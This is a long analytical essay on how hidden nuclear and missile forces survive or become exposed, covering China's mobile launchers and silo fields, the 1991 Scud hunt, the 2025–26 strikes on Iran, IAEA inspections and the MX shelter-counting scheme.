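In peacetime China stores nearly all its warheads separately from its missiles. This reduces the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, but the force needs time to get ready. It is meant to go on alert after *strategic warning*, meaning signs that another state is preparing a nuclear attack. Crews would then probably attach the warheads and drive the mobile missiles to their deployment areas, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

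Wu pieced together two launch sequences from Chinese press reports. In one, the launchers leave their tunnels when warned of an attack and hide under camouflage. If a launch order arrives, they drive to launch sites, raise their missiles and fire. In the other, they stay underground during the attack and come out afterward. Li cites a report of an exercise in which a crew launched 27 minutes after it began preparing.

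Both sequences begin at fixed places. A surprise attack could catch the launchers in their garrisons before they had warheads. An attacker who knew where the warheads were could instead destroy them, leaving the launchers with nothing to fire. A missile deep inside a mountain might survive, but bombs could collapse the entrances and trap it there. A tunnel with several well-hidden exits is therefore much safer than an equally deep one with a single known exit.

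The launchers become harder to find once they leave, but other vehicles travel with them. A unit armed with the DF-21, a medium-range mobile missile, includes six service vehicles, among them trucks for power, aiming and fire control. Wu also reports that Chinese missiles could fire only from launch sites that the military had surveyed in advance. An attacker who destroyed every such site could stop the missiles without finding any of them. Some of the sites are visible in commercial satellite photographs, which Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used in *Extensive Nuclear Missile Deployment Area Discovered in Central China* to identify nearly 60 launch pads for medium-range missiles around Delingha and Da Qaidam.

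Crews try to counter this surveillance by stopping and covering their vehicles when warned that a satellite is about to pass, but they cannot control everything that other people publish. Defense One (2021) reports that analysts learned about Chinese missile units from official announcements, social media and commanders' biographies. Wu relied partly on a military textbook that China had classified as secret but several American university libraries held.

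### The area-attack calculation

An attacker who does not know exactly where a launcher is can try to destroy everything in the area it could have reached. Suppose the launcher has driven for an hour at 40 kilometers an hour. It may be anywhere within 40 kilometers of its starting point. If each warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometers, the number of warheads needed is at least the ratio of the two areas:

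(40 ÷ 5)² = 64

After half an hour the launcher may be anywhere within 20 kilometers, and the minimum falls to 16 warheads. Doubling the time or the speed quadruples the number of warheads needed, while doubling the warhead's lethal radius cuts it to a quarter. These are minimums because circles must overlap to cover an area completely. Li's allowance for overlap raises the two figures to about 100 and 25.

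The launcher has time to move between the attacker's last sighting of it and the explosion of the warheads. Li assumed that a missile fired from an American submarine 4,000 kilometers away would take 14 minutes to arrive. If the attacker sees the launcher at the moment of firing, the launcher can travel only about 9 kilometers, and the attacker needs at least four warheads. If the sighting is already an hour old, the attacker needs at least 98.

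A garrison's location is most useful to an attacker while the launchers are inside, because one or two warheads may destroy all of them. A launcher that leaves at 40 kilometers an hour may be 200 kilometers away after five hours, and the attacker would need at least 1,600 warheads to cover the area within that radius. By then the garrison's location is almost useless for finding that launcher, although the attacker may still learn something by watching the roads nearby.

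The calculation favors the defender less if many launchers leave the same base together. After an hour, all of them are inside the same 40-kilometer circle, so the 64 warheads that would destroy one launcher would also destroy twelve, or about five warheads per launcher. A whole unit can thus be exposed for the first few hours if the attacker knows its base and departure time.

Roads affect how many warheads an attacker needs because a heavy launcher truck cannot go everywhere. Li calculated the number needed to destroy one launcher that had been moving for the 14 minutes of the attacking missile's flight. He used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometers of road per square kilometer, and a 100-kiloton warhead that destroys launchers within 2.9 kilometers.

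| Speed of launcher | Warheads needed, average road density | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li thought 90 kilometers an hour would be technically difficult for such a vehicle. At the two lower speeds, destroying 20 launchers would take between 40 and 320 warheads. At the highest speed on dense roads, it would take 1,600, still fewer than the 1,632 warheads of this type that the United States then had on its submarines. Li concluded that two dozen missiles had to be hidden as well as mobile, because mobility alone could not protect them if the attacker knew where they were when the attack began.

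Mountains hide vehicles from sensors, and a ridge may shield a launcher from an explosion on the other side. But a mountain valley may have only one road, which helps the attacker. After driving along it for an hour in an unknown direction, a launcher is somewhere on an 80-kilometer line. If each warhead covers 10 kilometers of road, the attacker needs eight warheads, instead of the 64 needed when the launcher can drive in any direction. The number of warheads grows in proportion to the driving time, rather than to its square, as it does on open ground. A plain with many roads gives the launcher more places to go, but more people may see it.

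The design of the DF-31, China's first road-mobile intercontinental missile, may reflect this problem. Li estimated its dimensions from online photographs and calculated that the loaded vehicle weighed 55.7 tons, just under the limit of about 56.1 tons for such vehicles on standard Chinese roads. He suspected that the designers had accepted a shorter range and a less powerful warhead to keep the missile small enough for ordinary roads. Wu notes that the vehicle still could not travel well off-road.

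### Radar, cameras and artificial intelligence

If an attacker can track a launcher continuously, the circle of its possible locations stays small. Li examined whether the United States could do this with a planned system of 21 radar satellites. Radar, unlike ordinary cameras, works at night and through cloud. In one mode, it detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency they cause in the returning signal.

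He found several ways the truck could escape the radar. On a street lined with three-story buildings, a satellite would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing the truck, because the buildings would block its view at low angles and the radar could not detect moving vehicles almost directly below. Trees close to the road could hide the truck almost completely. A truck driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight would also vanish for 36 to 100 seconds, because it would be moving neither toward the satellite nor away from it. If this happened at a busy intersection, the radar might then track the wrong vehicle.

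A flat-sided metal cover would weaken the signal returning to the satellite. Li calculated that reducing the truck's radar reflection to a fifth would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50. Reducing it to a fiftieth would raise the number to 200, and the theoretical limit would require 2,139. He thought so many satellites would be too expensive. His cost argument is weaker now that a private company has put thousands of communications satellites into orbit, though radar satellites need more power and larger antennas. His points about trees, hills and intersections do not depend on the price of satellites.

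In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) warned that concealment was becoming less reliable as protection for small nuclear arsenals. As an illustration, they modeled radar coverage of North Korea's roads from satellites and aircraft, accounting for terrain, and concluded that a combination of these sensors could observe most of the roads. China would be harder to monitor because it has about 80 times as much land, and much of it is far from anywhere American aircraft could safely patrol.

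Seeing most of the roads also doesn't mean an attacker can follow one truck continuously, but an attacker with nuclear weapons doesn't need to. If a sensor detects a launcher every 30 minutes and a missile takes 14 minutes to arrive, the last sighting is, in the worst case for the attacker, 44 minutes old when the warhead explodes. At 40 kilometers an hour, and with the 5-kilometer lethal radius used above, the attacker needs at least 35 warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached. With a detection every five minutes, the minimum falls to seven. More frequent observation can therefore make a large attack practical even if the launcher is out of sight between observations.

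The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that most scholars overestimate how hard it is to find mobile forces. During the Cold War, they say, American intelligence invested heavily in the problem and developed successful ways to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles. According to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, they also argued that the failed American search for Iraqi launchers in 1991 was a poor guide to a search for nuclear missiles, because the stakes would be much higher and the preparation much longer. Li's analysis does not rebut their argument, because it covers one radar system and an attacker could combine radar with cameras, intercepted messages, spies and sensors on the ground.

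AI could make it easier to combine such information. Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) describes mobile missiles and the methods of finding them as two systems that evolve in response to each other. Software can search far more images than human analysts can and compare them with other data, but its errors matter more when the targets are rare. Suppose a program examines 100,000 large trucks, identifies all 20 launchers among them, and wrongly marks one ordinary truck in a thousand. It will produce about 100 false targets along with the 20 real ones. If each target requires seven warheads, the attacker needs 840 warheads instead of 140, unless another source can identify the false targets.

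A defender can send out covered trucks the size of launchers as decoys on the same kinds of routes, preferably in cloudy weather, when cameras are of little use. It can also jam a radar by transmitting on its frequency, although the jamming may attract attention to the area. Li recommended relocating launchers in peacetime, without warheads, when China could choose the weather and the route. A launcher that reached a new hiding place unseen would be protected before a crisis began, and moving it would not cause alarm.

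The attacker also has to succeed at every stage against nearly every missile. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that thermonuclear weapons required "a kill rate very near 100 per cent" for safety. Suppose the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four stages: detecting a launcher, recognizing it, keeping track of it and destroying it. The chance of succeeding at all four is about 81%, so about four of the 20 missiles in the earlier example would survive on average.

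Missiles that survive a first strike must still get past missile defenses after launch. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese strategists regarded American missile defense as the most serious threat to their deterrent and worried that the United States might combine it with a first strike. A defense that could not stop 80 warheads might still stop four. An attacker with such a defense would no longer need to destroy every missile on the ground, so concealment would have to save more of them.

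### Why China built silos that everyone can see

Wu estimated in 2013 that China had about 240 warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2024) put the number at roughly 500, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) raised it to about 600. China is also adding some 350 silos, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They include three large fields for solid-fueled missiles. Private researchers identified the fields in commercial satellite images, so Beijing has to assume that the United States can target every silo.

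CSIS applied Wu's 2020 model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force projected for 2035. In the 2025 case, no silo-based missile was likely to survive an American nuclear strike. By 2035 no more than two or three would survive, even if China had filled its new silo fields with missiles already carrying warheads. Few mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If the force were on high alert, an attack in the 2030s might leave up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. Outsiders cannot check the model's assumptions about how accurate American weapons are and how likely launchers are to be detected. But the difference between peacetime and high alert is large enough to show how much China depends on moving its launchers in time.

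The silos still increase the number of warheads an attacker would need. Assigning two warheads to each of 350 silos would take 700. The New START treaty limited the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads, and CSIS assumes that Washington would keep half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia. That would leave 775, so an attack on the silos would leave only 75 for mobile launchers and other targets. The silos' locations are no longer secret, but China can still hide which ones contain missiles. An attacker who couldn't tell would have to use as many warheads on an empty silo as on a full one. The American plan to hide MX missiles among thousands of shelters relied on the same principle.

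Silos can also hold missiles that are ready to fire within minutes. With reliable early warning, China could launch them before the attacking warheads arrived, so their known positions would matter much less. At the time of the CSIS study, China had only three early-warning satellites. It also stored nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025*, so few of its missiles could have been launched in time. If China attaches more warheads and adds more satellites, it will depend less on concealment and more on people judging warnings correctly. *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, warned that a false alarm could then lead to nuclear war.

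Protection against a first strike may not be China's only motive. In 2022, Lyle Goldstein, writing for the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, argued that China wanted to secure its ability to retaliate and to prevent the United States from coercing it, especially over Taiwan. The USCC report raised the possibility that China would use a larger arsenal for coercion itself. Silos serve either purpose better than hidden missiles in one respect, because foreign governments can count them. Long and Green had predicted that a rising China would "not accept decisive nuclear inferiority in perpetuity", while Cunningham and Fravel expected a more modest expansion within the existing strategy. The arsenal has since grown faster than Cunningham and Fravel expected, although China's official policy is still not to use nuclear weapons first.

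That promise leaves open how China would respond if the United States attacked its nuclear missiles with conventional weapons. A nuclear response would break the promise, but waiting might leave China unable to retaliate. Chinese experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the government had decided what it would do but would not announce the decision. Most of the experts doubted that such an attack could disarm China, because the United States lacked the intelligence to locate the missiles.

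The area-attack calculation supports their emphasis on intelligence. If a conventional bomb destroys a launcher within 50 meters, an attacker would need at least 640,000 bombs to cover the area the launcher could reach in an hour. An attacker without nuclear weapons therefore has to see the launcher, or know where it will stop, and hit it before it moves on.

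## Iraq and Iran: launchers hunted from the air and inspected sites bombed

American and allied aircrews hunted mobile launchers with conventional weapons over Iraq in 1991, and American and Israeli aircrews did the same over Iran in 2025 and 2026. The United States, Britain and Israel have also bombed nuclear and military sites in the Middle East. International inspectors knew some of these sites well and had never seen others, so the attacks give some evidence of how much inspection helps an attacker.

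None of these attacks was a first strike on a nuclear arsenal, because Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons. The attackers dropped conventional bombs on conventionally armed missiles, nuclear plants and government buildings. They could miss some targets without risking nuclear retaliation from them, unlike a state trying to disarm a nuclear power.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

The Scud was a Soviet missile from the 1960s. Iraqi engineers had stretched the range of one version to about 650 kilometers with a lighter warhead and more fuel, which made it so unstable that it often broke up on the way down. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, called the missiles "militarily insignificant". But Iraq fired them at Israel hoping to draw it into the war, which might have driven Arab states out of the American-led coalition. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine,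 reports that senior officers later admitted underestimating this political effect. The air campaign turned to the mobile launchers only after four days.

The US Air Force later commissioned the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study of what the bombing had achieved. Frontline's *weapons*, a web page of the American television series, quotes the Survey's 1993 summary report. In 43 days the coalition carried out about 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's ballistic missiles. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The Survey concluded that most, and perhaps all, of these reported launchers were decoys, tanker trucks or other things that looked like launchers to radar and infrared sensors. It could not confirm that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers.

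UN inspectors who worked in Iraq after the war also found no hard evidence that aircraft had destroyed a launcher, and the Air Force had no reason to want such a poor result from a study it had paid for. This does not prove that aircraft destroyed none.

Iraq fired 86 missiles by the most widely accepted count, 40 at Israel and 46 at Saudi Arabia. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 of the launches but located the target well enough to drop weapons in only eight cases. They saw the flame of a missile that had already left, usually at night, and had to find a truck in the dark before it reached its hiding place. A launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, which left a search area of 78 square miles. The coalition would have needed about 26,000 bombs to cover that area blindly, if each bomb destroyed a launcher within 50 meters.

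Iraq's launcher crews relied on launch sites surveyed in advance and on prepared hiding places. The coalition had not identified the most important of these when the war began. Analysts eventually picked out dozens of possible forward support sites, according to a Defense Intelligence Agency study. If the coalition had known about them beforehand, it could have kept aircraft waiting overhead.

The hunt may still have slowed the Iraqi crews, since crews who expect aircraft overhead spend more time hiding and less time firing. They averaged 14.7 launches a week, and the rate generally fell as the war went on. The average was higher in Iraq's 1988 missile campaign against Iranian cities, but Iraq's aims were different then, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap the aircraft caused.

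### Iran's launchers under attack

Iran entered its first war with Israel, in June 2025, with a far larger force than Iraq's. It had thousands of missiles, hundreds of launchers and a network of underground bases that Iranian officials call missile cities. Israel attacked on June 13, the United States joined in on June 22, and the fighting stopped two days later. The Israeli military said it had disabled more than half of the launchers. Iran's salvos shrank from more than 100 missiles on the first day to a few dozen or fewer, but it fired about 550 ballistic missiles in all, some in the last hours of the war.

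On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and officials soon gave very different accounts of what Iran had left. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) gives the Israeli figure for March, and The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, gives the one for April. People familiar with US intelligence gave the American figures anonymously to Reuters (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) and CNN (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues), and for an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Israeli count of missiles and the last row come from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran.

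| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers left | Missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 11 | Israeli military | about a third | no figure |
| March 27 | US intelligence | no figure | about two-thirds at most, half of them probably damaged, destroyed or buried |
| Early April | US intelligence | about half, perhaps counting buried ones | no figure |
| Early April | Israeli military | 20–25% in working order | just over 1,000 of about 2,500 |
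| May 12 | US intelligence | about 70% | about 70% |
| May 26 | FDD | about half | half to two-thirds |

Almost everyone who published a number had a stake in it. The Israeli military and the Pentagon were assessing their own campaigns, and the Pentagon preferred to count launches instead of launchers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, said on March 19 that missile attacks on American forces were down 90%. FDD was arguing against commentators who thought the strikes had achieved little. Officials who leak a gloomier assessment may want to correct an exaggeration or to turn opinion against a war, and their anonymity makes it hard to tell which.

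The sources also disagreed about what counts as a loss. If a bomb collapses a tunnel entrance with an undamaged launcher inside, the launcher cannot fire that night, but a crew with excavators may have it back within days or weeks. An estimate of how many missiles will arrive tomorrow can leave that launcher out, but an estimate of what Iran will have next year has to include it. Digging out launchers probably explains much of the rise in the American estimate from about half in April to 70% in May, since a ceasefire in early April had given the crews time to work. By May only three of the missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz were still completely inaccessible. At many of the others, crews could use launchers already inside to move missiles elsewhere, and at some they could fire from the site itself.

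Analysts disagreed about how many missiles Iran had started with. The Jerusalem Post gives a range from 2,500, the Israeli military's figure, to about 6,000. If the attackers had confirmed destroying 800 missiles, that would be about a third of the lower total and 13% of the higher one. Iran had never declared the number, and its attackers could not tell how close they were to destroying the whole arsenal.

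### What had changed since 1991

The coalition also controlled the sky over Iraq, so control of the air alone does not explain the difference. In 1991 a fighter crew could stay over an area for only a limited time, and its sensors could not reliably tell a launcher from a tanker truck at night. A modern drone can circle over the same valley for a day or more, film a truck as it leaves a tunnel, and follow it until the drone or another aircraft attacks. These drones are slow and need protection from air defenses. In June 2025 Israeli aircraft, together with agents who launched small drones from inside Iran, destroyed enough radars and missile batteries in about two days for larger drones to patrol as far as Tehran.

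Iran had also given its attackers more fixed points to watch than Iraq had. Iraqi crews hid their trucks under highway bridges and in desert culverts, while many Iranian launchers sat in tunnel bases. The tunnels protected the launchers from bombs but had a limited number of exits, and satellites had photographed many of these exits during construction. The attackers could block an exit with a few bombs and then look for the excavators that came to clear it.

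Iran nevertheless kept firing. On one day in late March, nearly a month into the campaign, it fired 15 ballistic missiles and 11 drones at the United Arab Emirates. Its attacks on Gulf states also hit data centers. In June, the Irish Times' *Inside Iran's underground 'missile cities'* (2026) described the bases as battered but still firing. Two weeks later, American forces were again bombing missile, drone and radar sites, according to Sampson's *US strikes Iranian missile, drone, radar sites* (2026). Ellis-Jones's *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (2026) reported that in October, satellite images showed new construction and cleared wreckage at an underground airbase that had been attacked.

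Associated Press' *Iran shows underground 'missile city' as official claims war has wrecked US* (2026) reports that Iran displayed another underground missile base in November. Press TV's *Inside Iran's new underground missile city* (2026), from Iranian state media, describes footage of underground production lines and of missiles in the cargo compartments of commercial trucks. Iran made the film to impress its enemies, and it does not show how many such trucks exist. Still, disguising launchers as commercial trucks is a sound idea. American pilots bombed tanker trucks in 1991 because they looked like launchers, and pilots would make that mistake far more often if launchers looked like delivery trucks. The disguise would also put ordinary truck drivers in danger.

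By the lowest estimate in the table, an equally exposed state with 20 nuclear missiles would have kept four or five, but the percentages do not easily apply to a nuclear state. The attackers of Iran needed five weeks to reach that figure, and a nuclear state would hardly wait that long before firing. An attacker with nuclear warheads, however, would not have to see each truck and could bury tunnel exits more deeply. The war does show that an attacker with drones and control of the air can suppress a hidden force for a time without destroying it.

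### UN inspectors and Operation Desert Fox

The 1991 air campaign missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons program as well as its launchers. The target list had two nuclear sites when the war began, but UN inspectors later found more than 20, according to the Air Power Survey. Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for two decades, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that treaty members do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had regularly inspected the sites Iraq declared. The weapons program continued at undeclared sites, which secrecy protected from the bombing. Inspectors with much wider powers found them after the war.

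These inspectors came from the IAEA and from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in April 1991 to dispose of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts from member states and used photographs from an American U-2. This meant information could also flow back to Washington.

Iraq moved documents and equipment to keep them from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began to study the people who moved them. Most belonged to the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected Saddam Hussein. Inspectors followed them by listening to their radio traffic with equipment that Western governments supplied. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, an American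 inspector who had resigned in August 1998, said that Washington had taken over the operation. Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, denied that the commission had spied for the United States.

In December 1998 Butler reported that Iraq was not cooperating and withdrew his staff. Hours later the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four nights of attacks on about 100 targets. Only about a dozen were plants connected with missiles or banned weapons. Many more were air defenses, command posts, and the barracks and offices of the security organizations that UNSCOM had been studying. The defense analyst William Arkin examined the target list and concluded that intelligence from the inspections had made such precise targeting possible.

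His conclusion is plausible, but the two governments never explained how they chose each building, and they also had satellites, intercepts and defectors. If he is right, the damage came from the search for hidden items, which taught the inspectors which guards worked in which buildings and how they communicated. The declared factories were not the source, since any satellite could find them and few were on the list. A state that uses its best security units to hide weapons from inspectors may expose those units. After the bombing, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years.

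### How the attackers learned of Natanz, Fordow and the Syrian reactor

Iran's main nuclear sites were publicly known by 2025, though not originally because Iran had declared them. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and inspectors first visited it in February 2003. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5%, and bombs normally need about 90%.

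Iran built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies watched the construction for several years. They already knew the location when Iran told the IAEA, in a short letter on September 21, 2009, that it was building another plant. Four days later the leaders of the three countries announced where it was. American officials believed Iran had written only because it had discovered that they knew about the plant.

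The IAEA and Iran disagreed about whether the letter came too late. The older version of the rule required a state to submit design information for a new plant about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The newer version requires it as soon as the state decides to build. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that Iran stopped applying the newer version in 2021. Declaring a plant at the planning stage leaves it exposed for years before it is finished, when it can be destroyed without spreading radioactive material.

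With North Korean help, Syria built an undeclared reactor near the Euphrates in the desert of Deir ez-Zor. Walls and a roof hid its shape from satellites, and Syria placed no air defenses nearby because they would have attracted attention. Israeli intelligence nevertheless obtained photographs from inside the building, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on the night of September 5–6, 2007. IAEA inspectors first visited the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

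Secrecy protected the Syrian reactor for several years, but the site was neither hardened nor defended, so a single leak left it with no protection. Fordow was also discovered before it was finished, but the mountain above still protected it, and only the United States had bombs heavy enough to attack it from the air with much hope of success.

Declared sites are not always attacked. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA by June 2025. The agency found that attacks that month affected eight of them and left 13 untouched, including a research reactor in Tehran and the power plant at Bushehr. Inspectors have never seen the remaining one, a new plant at Isfahan. The attackers mostly chose facilities that enriched uranium or handled the enriched material. Israel bombed Iraq's declared Osirak reactor in 1981 on the same reasoning, that it could contribute to a bomb.

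### What inspectors added

Inspections added almost nothing to what an attacker already knew about where Natanz and Fordow were. They may have added more for two workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA monitored both workshops under the 2015 nuclear agreement until Iran cut off access in 2021, and Israel bombed them in June 2025. The attackers had other sources for these sites too, and saboteurs had already attacked one of the workshops in 2021.

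Inspectors had walked through the halls at Fordow, counted the centrifuges and checked the design against Iran's drawings, but the American plan for destroying the plant seems to have rested on other work. In June 2025 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said specialists at a Pentagon agency had studied the site since 2009, tracking the digging, the rock removed from the tunnels, and the ventilation and electrical systems. On June 22 American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest bombs on Fordow, aiming at two ventilation shafts. Israel also had drawings and photographs of the site from the Iranian nuclear archive its agents stole in 2018. Both attackers therefore had enough material of their own to plan without inspectors' information. They may still have used it, since a government would be unlikely to admit doing so.

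The inspectors contributed most by establishing what the sites contained. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this themselves, a quantity that satellites could not have measured. They also knew where Iran had stored much of it. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reported that a tunnel complex at Isfahan had held uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. According to ThePrint, this was the first confirmation that such uranium had been stored there.

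Such figures help an attacker choose among known sites and also affect whether it attacks at all. Iran's growing stock of 60% uranium was a large part of the Israeli case for war. In the years after the 2015 agreement, the same inspectors had reported that Iran's stock was small and that enrichment at Fordow had stopped, which gave opponents of an attack their best evidence. Inspection made Iran's program more visible in both periods, but whether this put Iran in more danger depended mainly on what the inspectors found.

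### Iran's accusation and the suspension of inspections

In June 2025 Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving Israel confidential information, including the names of nuclear scientists, some of whom Israel later killed. Iranian media published documents that they said proved this, but outsiders could not verify them. Iran also blamed the agency's reports for preparing the way for Israel's attack. On June 12, the day before the attack began, the agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors work. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that nobody could believe a report had caused the war and that the report contained nothing new. He also said that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

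Iran later made a more careful argument that did not depend on any claim of spying. The United States belongs to the 35-nation board that receives the agency's reports. In November 2026 Iran told member states that Washington would inevitably learn what inspectors found and that there was no guarantee it would not use the information for further attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran also pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran insisted in a letter to the agency that inspection data stay confidential.

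The argument is stronger after an attack than before one. Before June 2025, inspectors told the United States little about Fordow's location or depth. An inspector who entered the plant now could report whether the bombs had reached the centrifuge hall, which machines still worked and whether the uranium was under the rubble. Attackers need this battle damage assessment to decide whether to bomb again. The IAEA had to judge the damage from commercial satellite images (IAEA 2025), and even governments with better satellites cannot see into a buried hall.

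Iran's conduct broadly fits this concern, but it would also fit a wish to hide a weapons program. On July 2, 2025, its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors returned to the undamaged Bushehr plant in late August, and in September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for all the declared sites. Iran canceled that agreement on November 20, the day the agency's board adopted a new resolution demanding information. By late February 2026 it had nonetheless let inspectors into 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once, and the thirteenth was a construction site with no nuclear material. It had not let them into any of the damaged facilities. Since the second war began, inspectors have worked only at Bushehr.

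Grossi has rejected the idea that a state may refuse inspections until threats against it end. The safeguards agreement contains no such exception. He has also said that the agency would consider Iran's security concerns when arranging access. For the new plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to examine the design information in Tehran, at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization, and to visit the site later if possible. Inspectors would still have needed to see the building to verify the drawings, so this arrangement would only have delayed the disclosure of the entrance.

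### The missing uranium

The IAEA can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has, in what form or where. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of such material, but by November 2026 it had made none for 17 months. Grossi has said that the 60% uranium would be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, says that some centrifuges probably survived too, possibly at the plant that inspectors never visited.

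In July 2026 Grossi told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, a judgment made from outside them (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). Satellite images from before the second war showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, which could mean that workers were repairing the complex, sealing it or taking something out. A few hundred kilograms of uranium in steel cylinders fit easily into ordinary trucks. The inspectors' last figure for the quantity remains the best starting point for any estimate, but their knowledge of where the uranium is may have gone out of date within hours of the first bombs.

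Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and agreed to an inspection on June 13, but the war began that morning. Iran has since said that the plant came under attack. Diplomats believe it is inside the tunnel complex that the United States and Israel bombed, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Because Iran had disclosed only the plant's existence and rough location, its enemies knew to look for it, but no one could confirm that they had destroyed it.

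## Agreements that disclosed numbers or sites without exposing the force

In November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites, arguing that what they saw could help the next attack. Other governments have tried to give a rival some facts about their weapons while withholding those an attacker needs most. The United States once designed a system of missiles that Soviet satellites could count but not locate. Moscow later declared the bases of its mobile missiles to Washington, and India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear sites every January since 1992. North Korea refused to hand over a list in 2018, and three researchers then worked out how a state could commit to a complete list and reveal it one entry at a time.

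### Counting the MX missiles from orbit

On September 7, 1979, President Carter announced a plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, at a projected cost of $33 billion, according to a State Department history. In June he had signed SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited each side's missile launchers and relied on satellites to check the numbers. The Air Force therefore had to let the Soviet Union confirm by satellite that the shelters held only 200 missiles, without revealing which shelters held them. The United States also expected the Soviet Union to build mobile missiles, and wanted to set a precedent for making those countable too.

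Soviet analysts would count the missiles mainly by watching them arrive. *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979) described the method for the Congressional Budget Office. Workers would slowly assemble each missile and its launcher in view of satellites, several miles from the shelters. The missile would then enter the shelter area on a special railroad. The process would take several days, which would give the analysts time to count. Workers would build the dummy missiles inside the shelter area, so that nobody could confuse an arriving dummy with a real missile. No building there would be suitable for assembling real missiles, and no road from outside would be strong enough for the trucks that carried them.

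By 1981 the Air Force had replaced the railroad with a strengthened road. *The MX Weapon System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, describes barriers between that road and each cluster of 23 shelters. A crew had to remove the barrier to deliver a missile, and satellites could detect the disturbance.

Soviet analysts would thus have known the total number of missiles, the position of every shelter and that each cluster held one missile, but not which of the cluster's 23 shelters it was in. An attacker who fired one warhead at a randomly chosen shelter in each cluster could expect to hit about nine of the 200 missiles (200 ÷ 23). Knowing the total would hardly have helped, because an attacker who wanted to destroy every missile would have had to fire at all 4,600 shelters, whether they held 150 missiles or 200.

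Watching the entrance could not prove that nobody had smuggled in extra missiles, and the Carter administration apparently wanted satellites to see inside the shelters too. Satellites might not have seen to the bottom of a vertical shelter, which was one reason for laying the missiles on their sides. An early press report, *U.S. Plans MX Missile 'Race Tracks'*, described doors that crews would open from time to time. The New York Review of Books described four portholes in each roof. The design that GAO reviewed had two, each under five feet of earth, and the Air Force would have to dig up and remove the covers at least once a year.

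Opening every port in a cluster would show where the missile was at that moment. The Air Force could then hide it again by sending the truck to all 23 shelters, making the same stop at each, and leaving the missile at one. The schedule determined how many missiles would be exposed at a time. Time reported that the shelter roofs could all open simultaneously. If that meant the roofs in every cluster, the whole force would have been exposed at once. If the Air Force instead opened one cluster at a time and took a day to reshuffle it, only one missile would be exposed on any day, and the yearly check would take 200 days.

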